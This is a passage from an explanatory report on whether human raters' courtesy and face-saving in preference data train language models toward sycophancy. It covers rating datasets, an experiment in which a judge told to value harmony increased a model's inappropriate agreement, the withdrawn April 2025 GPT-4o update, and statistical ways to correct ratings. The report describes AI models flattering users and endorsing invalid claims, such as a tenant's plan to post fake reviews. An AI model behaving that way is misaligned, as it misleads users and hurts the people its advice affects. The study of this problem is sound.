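| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

The third row is the best test of flattery. In one of the paper's examples of a moral question, a landlord ignored black mold until a tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant now plans to destroy the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. A good answer can sympathise, but it should object to the fake accounts. When the user's moral claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

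These results weaken the broad claim that people train models to flatter because they generally like agreement. Much of the lean toward agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and the datasets lean in different directions on the claims that most need correcting. When the grader counted only clearly inappropriate agreement, the gap shrank to 2.3% in HH-RLHF, 2.0% in Chatbot Arena and 0.1% in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked unfair criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 4.1%, about twice the lean toward inappropriate agreement.

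Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that models could learn to flatter even if raters aren't being polite. If most of the claims in a dataset are correct, raters will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model could learn that agreement is good in general.

The measured gaps are probably somewhat smaller than the real ones, because the grading was noisy. The researchers repeated the grading with two other AI graders, and any two of the three agreed only 54% to 61% of the time about which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they were tied. Random errors shrink a gap without reversing it. All three graders found a positive overall gap in every dataset, and the gap for Community Alignment never exceeded 3.4%.

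### Whether culture explains the difference

Community Alignment recruited raters across several countries and shows the least flattery of the datasets compared. It might be expected to show more if raters from face-conscious cultures were teaching models to flatter, but the datasets differ in too many ways for this result to count as a finding about culture. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples involved the user's beliefs about themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. The raters also had different instructions and saw answers from different models.

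The paper has no breakdown for the five countries, but two partial checks count against a cultural explanation. The first covers only the English comparisons, about 29% of the total, where the gap was +0.7%, which implies a gap of about +1.8% in the other languages. The English part is therefore even more balanced than the rest, whereas it should have resembled Chatbot Arena if raters working in other languages were the reason Community Alignment looks so balanced.

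The second check covers only raters in the United States. They leaned toward agreement when the user was wrong about a fact (+10.1%) and away from it when the user made a contested claim about themselves (−14.2%). Each figure is based on fewer than 400 comparisons, so the margins of error are at least 7 points. Still, raters in a single country appear to have rewarded agreement on some subjects and penalised it on others. The figure for invalid moral claims would matter most, but there were too few American comparisons to report one.

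The rater's role seems a better explanation than nationality. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so when a moral claim is invalid, an honest answer would often embarrass the voter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that these voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment raters may think more explicitly about values. Chatbot Arena voters also leaned slightly toward the more challenging answer (−3.5%) when their claim was wrong but they had signalled openness to criticism. The other two datasets did not show this lean, so it only weakly supports the explanation.

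Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer a related explanation for social sycophancy, which is that training centres on the user and leaves out everyone else the advice affects. When a tenant asks about fake reviews, for example, only the tenant rates the answer, even though it also affects the landlord.

### Judges told to value harmony

These comparisons don't show that preferences changed a model, because the researchers examined existing choices without training a model on them. Measuring flattery before and after training is also difficult. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports ELEPHANT rates at successive stages of three training pipelines. At the earliest stage, when the models had learned only to predict text, just 15% to 48% of their answers were coherent and addressed the user's situation.

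Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models in a separate experiment, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers from a list that an earlier study had observed in real conversations with AI. These included supportiveness, empathy, courtesy and social harmony. They had a language model write scoring instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Those for courtesy described a great answer as one that "never contradicts or embarrasses the user", which is close to a definition of face-saving.

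For each value, they trained one copy of a small model with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and the training program converted each score *r*<sub>i</sub> into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the average score for that group of answers and *σ* is the standard deviation of those scores. The program then made answers with a positive advantage more likely. A judge that added 2 points to every answer would raise *r*<sub>i</sub> and *μ* equally and leave the advantage unchanged, so uniform courtesy toward the model would have no effect. The model does change if the judge gives extra points only to answers that spare the user's feelings.

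The researchers tested the results on 3,328 invented messages, written to tempt a model into endorsing a doubtful claim. After 1,000 training steps, the average rates of inappropriate agreement were as follows:

| Judge's instructions | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasise the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasise its opposite | 36.9% |

For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasise the value inappropriately agreed more often than its counterpart. The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3.0 points after 1,000. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points, and was 4.0 points for social harmony.

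This experiment comes closest to showing that a face-saving norm can pass from the judge into the model. It also shows that this can happen without a polite human, since the judge was a program. But the effect was modest, the experiment used one small model, and the researchers had chosen values they expected to produce it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. A developer that tells human raters to reward supportive answers might get a similar result, though the experiment did not test this.

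### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model involved feedback from ordinary users rather than paid raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version praised users so lavishly that the company soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

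Users' approval is a plausible cause. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2026 research in which people rated sycophantic models as better and trusted them more, even though the models' advice made people less willing to repair their relationships. OpenAI also used thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences to test new models on small groups of users before release. Users' taste for flattery could therefore have helped shape the model in training and then made it look like an improvement in testing.

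However, OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher training data, and the company thought each may have contributed. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Another source of reward had apparently been encouraging the flattery. The company did not compare users from different countries, and no one can tell from a thumbs-up whether a user was being polite to ChatGPT or enjoying the praise.

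Memory could have affected flattery without any change in the ratings. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the judge's instructions. Another person's profile made little difference. A model can therefore become more flattering after its training has ended. The raters may still be responsible, since earlier ratings may have trained the models to agree with people, and the profile only supplied what this user would like to hear.

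### Models trained on raters from four countries

The most direct attempt to find raters' culture in a trained model is a small exploratory experiment at Stanford. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM dataset raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, leaving out conversations about values or controversial subjects. They trained a separate copy of a very small language model on each country's pairs, and tested whether each copy had picked up its raters' writing style or their national opinions.

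The style comparison covered only the American and British copies, using 290 short texts and 22 features. Three features differed reliably. The American copy used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. Hedging, also among the 22, did not differ reliably. About one feature would be expected to pass the usual statistical test by chance. A program that tried to tell the two copies apart by style was right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

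The researchers gave all four copies questions from international surveys and scored how closely their answers matched those of people in each country, with 1 being a perfect match. Every copy matched American and British opinion best, at about 0.74, and Chilean and Mexican opinion less well, at 0.70 to 0.72. None was reliably closer to its own raters' country. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries slightly worse than they matched the others on average, though these differences could be due to chance.

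This is weak evidence against the idea that raters' culture passes into models, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The model was tiny, and most of its opinions probably came from earlier training. The researchers paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, even when their scores differed by only 2 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, so some pairs may have reflected hardly any preference.

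The design was even less suited to detecting face-saving. The same rater scored both answers in a pair, so a national habit of generous scoring would have cancelled out before training began. A national preference for gentle answers could have remained in the data, but nobody measured whether the four copies differed in how readily they praised users or avoided correcting them. None of the raters lived in East or Southeast Asia.

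## Ways to detect and correct the distortion

A developer can try to prevent softened ratings while collecting them, or adjust the scores afterward. A better rating form can remove most differences in how people use a scale, but it does much less to stop raters from softening scores to spare someone's feelings. Statistical corrections have the same weakness, and they can also erase real differences of opinion.

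### What each change to the task can do

| Measure | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice or ranking | Habits of agreeing, avoiding the ends of a scale or using high numbers | A preference for the gentler answer |
| Anonymity | Fear of offending people or losing pay, if raters believe the promise | Scale habits, courtesy toward the model |
| A neutral third party who asks | Courtesy toward the developer | A wish to please the third party, scale habits |
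| Statements worded both ways | Acquiescence | Courtesy |
| Planted answers of known quality | Nothing directly, but they show how far off a rater is | The reason she is off |
| Permission to criticise | Doubt about whether criticism is welcome | Scale habits, and possibly a new urge to look tough |
| A checklist of specific faults | Different ideas of what "good" means | Faults that a rater sees and leaves out |

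Carla sincerely likes the gentle answer, so the only measure likely to change her score is a checklist that asks about accuracy instead.

### Ranking instead of rating

*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared the two methods among business students in 16 countries. In one survey, 1,965 undergraduates rated the importance of things like high earnings and friendly colleagues on a five-point scale. In a later survey, 1,714 MBA students rated a longer list on a seven-point scale. They also read short workplace scenarios and ranked the three solutions they liked best.

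Someone who ranks solutions can't agree with all of them or put them all in the middle, so ranking removes both habits. To see whether the rankings were also more meaningful, the researchers grouped countries by how similar their students' answers were, adding four countries that only the later survey covered. American students' rankings were most similar to those of students in Ireland and Canada, but their ratings were most similar to those of students in Malaysia and Greece, probably because American, Malaysian and Greek students all gave high scores freely. However, the ratings and rankings covered different topics, which could explain some of the difference.

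One of the scenarios is about face. A manager's superior describes a product wrongly in front of clients, and the manager has no discreet way to tell him. The possible responses include politely correcting him and pretending to be responsible for the mistake. A student who wants to protect the superior can rank taking the blame first. Ranking doesn't discourage this, just as forced choice doesn't stop a rater from picking the answer that spares the user.

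Comparisons also hide absolute quality. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that a rater who can only choose between two answers has no way to report that both are bad. Graded comparisons don't solve this, and courtesy can distort them in another way. The datasets that *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes use labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". A polite rater might choose the right answer but call it only slightly better.

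Lengthening the rating scale is a smaller change, and its benefits are easy to overstate. The better evidence for it is that countries differed less on Harzing's seven-point scale than on the five-point one. A standard measure of the differences between countries was 69% lower for midpoint responding and 43% lower for extreme responding. The share of midpoint answers also fell from 21.2% to 13.2%, and the share of answers at the ends fell from 28.2% to 23.2%. These drops are weaker evidence because people choosing at random would have shown similar or larger ones, from 20% to 14.3% for the midpoint and from 40% to 28.6% for the ends. The longer scale barely affected agreement, which exceeded disagreement by about 57 percentage points in both surveys.

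### Who asks, and whether criticism is welcome

Anonymity and having a neutral party ask for the ratings both address Ben's courtesy toward the chatbot's makers. The benefit would probably vary, as it did when researchers moved interviews away from clinics. Hiding the developer's name takes little effort, so it is probably worth doing anyway.

If raters are fully anonymous, a developer can't tell which scores came from the same person and so can't estimate that person's habits. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters, needs a stable identifier for each rater. A code that links a rater's scores to one another but not to her name would allow this calibration and keep her anonymous, as long as nobody uses the code to decide her pay.

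Explicit permission to criticise might help raters who are unsure whether the developer wants bad news. "Please be honest" is a weak version, since Yoon's experiment suggested that asking people to be informative mostly changes how honest they want to appear. A stronger version makes finding faults the task, for example by telling raters that many answers contain an error and asking them to find it. A rater who names an error is then cooperating rather than complaining. Some raters may invent faults to seem thorough, so the developer should include flawless answers to see how often this happens.

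### Statements worded both ways

Suppose a rater uses a five-point scale to judge two statements, "This answer is accurate" and "This answer contains errors". If her private judgment of its accuracy is *v*, a frank rater would answer *v* to the favourable statement and 6 − *v* to the unfavourable one. Acquiescence adds *a* to both answers. Courtesy adds *c* to the favourable answer and subtracts *c* from the unfavourable one. The developer reverses the unfavourable answer and averages the two:

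$$\frac{(v + a + c) + \big[6 - (6 - v + a - c)\big]}{2} = v + c$$

The acquiescence cancels and the courtesy remains. Using only one of the statements would leave both in the score.

Results from real surveys are less clear. In *Clusters of cultures*, van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016) analysed answers from 64,602 people in 47 European countries to 15 statements about family and gender roles, some modern and some traditional. In a group of 31 mostly Eastern European countries, people who agreed that a job is the best way for a woman to be independent also tended to agree that most women really want a home and children. The researchers then added a term for each person's general readiness to agree, which they assumed affected every statement equally. With this term included, people who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with the other, as expected, but the relationship was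 weak.

Even with this term, the statistical model fitted that group of countries poorly. People there may not have seen the two statements as opposites, since someone can believe both that women want children and that jobs make them independent. A developer that words its questions both ways should therefore use pairs that contradict each other, such as "The dose is correct" and "The dose is wrong".

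### Planted answers and fault checklists

A developer can mix in answers whose faults it already knows and see how raters score them. A high score for a bad answer could mean that the rater was being kind, but it could also mean that she missed the fault. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using AI judges that scored answers from 1 to 5:

| | Known-correct answers | Known-wrong answers | Gap |
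|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Judges with the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

When the judges weren't given the correct answer, they looked lenient toward wrong answers and harsh toward right ones, although much of this came from not knowing which was which. Human raters may behave differently, but it makes sense to give them the correct answer too. A rater who has the correct dose in front of her and still gives a 5 to an answer that is off by a factor of ten isn't doing so because she doesn't know the dose.

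Checklists replace an overall score with a record of specific faults. Translation researchers already do this with a framework called MQM, in which raters mark individual errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compares MQM with overall ratings. In the version that *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes, each error adds a penalty that depends on its type and severity, and a passage without errors scores zero.

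Suppose raters use a checklist that deducts 5 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one. An answer about a medicine gives the wrong dose, omits a mild side effect and misspells a word, so a frank rater deducts 7 points. A courteous rater deducts only 3 if she marks the wrong dose as minor, and 2 if she leaves it out. She no longer has to choose a harsh overall score, but she still has to report embarrassing errors. Questions with checkable answers, such as "Does the dose match the leaflet?", leave less room for kindness than severity grades do.

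Specific questions also help when raters interpret the same term differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater can still give consistent scores, so repeating questions can't reveal the difference.

### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest statistical correction compares each score with the same rater's other scores. The developer subtracts the rater's average, *m*, and divides by the standard deviation of her scores, *d*:

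$$z = \frac{s - m}{d}$$

Julia and Karim each rate four answers. Julia's average is 5.75 and Karim's is 2.75, and both have a standard deviation of 0.83.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia's score | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Karim's score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Standardised score, both raters | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 |

If Julia and Karim rated the same four answers, or equally good ones, standardising their scores shows that they agree about which answers are better and by how much. If Julia rated a good model and Karim rated a poor one, the three-point gap between their scores may be entirely real, and standardising erases it, making the two models look equally good. We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

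Assigning answers to raters at random makes the correction safer, but only once each rater has judged many answers. If the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average quality of a random batch of four will typically differ from the overall average by 0.75 points, compared with 0.15 points for a batch of 100. This is a practical concern. *Experts, Errors, and Context* describes a translation competition that standardises each rater's scores even though raters judge different documents for different systems.

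Standardising removes the offset and the stretch factor in the earlier score model. It can't restore distinctions that a rater never recorded, for example because she refuses to give scores below 4. It also doesn't remove a preference for gentle answers, because that preference changes how she ranks the answers.

*Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* warns that the method can also create new errors by exaggerating the range of a cultural trait and producing false relationships with other variables. It recommends using statements with opposite wording instead. Harzing and colleagues add that the method suits only questionnaires that cover many topics. If every question is about chatbot safety, for instance, a rater's average may reflect her opinion of it rather than her answering habits.

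### A test with music in three countries

A recent experiment shows what standardising ratings can reveal and how easily people can misread the result. For *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) had 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan listen to clips that an AI model had generated from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty". Each person gave 36 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well words such as "sweet", "sad" or "hot" described the clips.

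Japanese listeners gave an average rating of 2.69, while the averages in Argentina and Italy were 1.98 and 1.97. The researchers measured the size of the country effect with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Effect | Raw ratings | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Country, overall level | 0.069 | below 0.001 |
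| Country and descriptive word | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Country, prompt and descriptive word | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The countries' ratings no longer differed overall, but the pattern of ratings still did. For example, people in Italy and Japan tended to hear rough, dissonant clips as sour, while people in Argentina tended to hear them as bitter.

Spanio and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in level came from how people used the scale. The Japanese ratings were higher for both positive and negative emotions, which supports this conclusion because it is hard to explain as an opinion about the clips. The disappearance of the country effect after standardising does not. Standardising gives every participant an average of zero, so it would have removed the effect even if Japanese listeners really had heard more taste and emotion in the music.

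The high Japanese average may reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale rather than a tendency to agree, although the researchers use the average rating as their index of acquiescence. Only 26% of Japanese ratings were a 1 or a 5, compared with nearly half in the other two countries. Most words don't describe a given clip, so someone who avoids the bottom of the scale will give many 2s and 3s instead of 1s, which raises their average. This would fit Harzing's earlier finding that Japanese respondents favoured the midpoint but agreed the least. If this explanation is right, a developer who adjusts the ratings for a tendency to agree will be correcting for the wrong habit.

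The patterns that remain after standardising matter most for preference data. If raters in one country favoured gentle answers more than raters in another, that difference would also remain.

### Using shared examples as anchors

Standardising assumes that raters saw equally good answers. Anchoring vignettes avoid that assumption by comparing raters directly. In a survey, everyone judges the same short descriptions of invented people or situations before answering the main questions, and researchers use those judgments to work out how each person uses the scale. A developer could do this by having every rater score the same few chatbot answers.

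The earlier example left open whether Ben adds 2 points to everything or raises poor answers more than good ones, because both habits turn a 3 into a 5. Suppose he now rates two anchor answers that deserve a 1 and a 5. If he scores them 3 and 7, he adds 2 to everything, and the developer should subtract 2. If he scores them 4 and 6, he is compressing the scale, and the correction is

$$v = 2s - 7$$

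Both corrections turn the rater's 5 back into a 3, but one turns a 4 into a 2 and the other turns it into a 1. Choosing between them requires the anchors, because his single score is consistent with both.

*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) used a similar method. Raters for many language pairs also scored a shared set of 1,000 machine translations into English by comparing each with an English reference. The researchers used the results to adjust scores with a straight-line formula like Ben's. They acknowledged that comparing two English sentences differs from judging a translation against its source, but assumed that raters would apply the same standards to both.

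Anchors depend on raters agreeing about how good the anchor answers are, apart from how they use the scale, and scoring them as they score everything else. Raters from different cultures may disagree about quality, since a blunt answer might seem efficient in one country and rude in another. A rater who knows that an anchor is an invented example has nobody to offend, and may score it more frankly than real answers. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the rater's other scores need no correction. The anchors therefore have to look like ordinary answers from the model being judged.

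### Models with a severity for each rater

Another method estimates the quality of the answers and the habits of the raters together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. In terms of chatbot ratings, it sets the log-odds of a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1 at

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

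Here *θ* is the quality of the answer, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the question, *α* is the rater's severity and *τ*<sub>k</sub> is the threshold for moving up to score *k*. If Julia's severity is 2 units below Karim's, her odds of giving the higher of any two neighbouring scores are about 7.4 times his. Unlike standardising, the model can allow for the chance that Karim saw worse answers, provided enough raters judged some of the same answers.

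This version gives each rater one severity but uses the same thresholds for everyone. It can represent a rater who is lenient throughout, but not one who is lenient only toward bad answers. To represent the second kind of rater, a developer could give each rater her own thresholds, *τ*<sub>jk</sub> for rater *j*. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, so this requires many more ratings from each person, and each person has to use the whole scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the shared-threshold model to human and AI ratings of summaries and includes a check that both groups used all five scores.

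Specialists in Rasch models would object to the extra thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition treats a poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, and doesn't adjust the model to improve the fit. On that view, a developer that found a rater with odd thresholds should investigate why she avoids low scores.

*PEBS* deals with raters who have given few scores by pulling each rater's estimated habits toward the average. A simplified version for the offset multiplies the estimate by

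$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where *σ*<sub>b</sub> is how much offsets vary between raters, *σ* is the random variation in a single rating and *n* is the number of ratings. If these are 1 point and 1.5 points, a rater who has scored four answers 2 points higher than others did gets a correction of 1.3 points. After 100 answers, the correction would be nearly the full 2 points.

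All these methods assume that a rater's habits stay the same whatever she is judging, but courtesy may depend on what is being judged. Ben might be lenient only toward the chatbot his friend helped build. Katoch and colleagues address a similar problem in AI judges with a term for a judge's affinity for particular models. They estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.41, which would give such a model a 60% chance of beating an equally good rival. The same term could represent Ben's loyalty if raters with no such connection judged the same chatbots, but the estimate would be identical if he simply liked that chatbot's style. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that removing known biases doesn't prove that the corrected score measures the right thing.

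### Whether to correct at all

Every correction treats some differences between people as errors, though they may reflect real values. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues treat readiness to agree as a cultural difference worth studying, not just a source of bias. Fischer and colleagues caution that response styles can reflect personality, so researchers shouldn't automatically discard them. Correcting for response style could have hidden the stricter view of disobedience among parents of Turkish origin in Germany.

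Corrections can also reduce a group's influence. Consistency filters may drop people who see little harm, and a group that scores low on responsiveness to severity may simply disagree with the experts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes a scheme for translation that gives more weight to raters who mark more errors, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. If people in one culture leave out small faults to be polite, that scheme would reduce their influence.

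But leaving the scores alone doesn't treat raters equally either. The same paper points out that harsh raters can dominate an average. Suppose Leo gives answer A a 1 and answer B a 5, while Mina gives A a 6 and B a 5. B wins with an average of 5 to A's 3.5 because Leo's scores are further apart. If people in Mina's country habitually avoid extreme scores, their preferences will count for less whenever they disagree with people like Leo. Standardising the scores would produce a tie. That would be fairer if Leo simply tends to spread his scores widely, but not if he gave A a 1 because it was dangerous.

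The reply shows that raw scores aren't neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular correction. Developers should at least keep the original scores, train one reward model on them and another on the corrected scores, and check where the two models disagree. To justify removing part of a score as courtesy, they would need evidence that it depends on who will see the rating.

### An experiment that could identify a face effect

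The most useful experiment would change the audience while keeping the answers the same. Raters in several countries would judge chatbot answers with known faults, along with some flawless ones, and would have the correct facts in front of them. Each fault would appear in both a blunt answer and a gentle one. The researchers would guarantee everyone's pay and randomly vary three things:

- **Reader:** the engineers who built the chatbot, the rater's own supervisor, or an outside group that will never pass on individual scores. (The ratings should really go to those readers, so that nobody has to be deceived.)
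- **Wording:** "This answer is accurate" or "This answer contains errors".
- **Format:** agreement from 1 to 7, a forced choice between two answers, or a checklist of faults.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Changing the reader | Changing the wording | Changing the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy toward the makers | Flawed answers look better when the engineers will read the ratings | They look better with either wording | Raters also tick fewer faults for the engineers, and may choose the gentle answer more often |
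| Protecting one's own face | Ratings change when the supervisor will read them, in either direction | The change appears with either wording | Checklists and choices may also change |
| Acquiescence | No effect | Raters agree too often with both statements | The effect disappears in forced choice |
| Midpoint responding | No effect | Flawed answers look too good and flawless ones too bad with either wording | The effect disappears in forced choice |
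| Different values | No effect | No effect | Countries still favour different answers in forced choice |

To test whether courtesy varies with culture, the researchers would compare the effect of the reader in different countries. Suppose raters in one country give flawed answers an average of 4.6 when the engineers will read the scores and 3.8 when only outsiders will. In another country, the averages are 3.5 and 3.2. The difference in courtesy is then

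$$(4.6 - 3.8) - (3.5 - 3.2) = 0.5$$

This calculation removes the effects of how raters use the scale and what they value, as long as these don't depend on who will read the scores. They could still explain the 0.6-point gap between the two countries when only outsiders will read the scores.

If raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the study would need about 125 raters for each type of reader in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Comparing only two countries couldn't show that culture was the cause, because they would also differ in wealth, schooling and experience with chatbots. The study would need many countries and should also measure how much each rater cares about face. If scores rose equally in every country when engineers were the readers, raters would be showing courtesy, but culture would not explain it.

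This design wouldn't detect Anna's courtesy toward the chatbot itself, because that courtesy doesn't depend on who reads the score. Detecting it would require the test proposed earlier, which compares scores given in the chat with scores given on a separate form.
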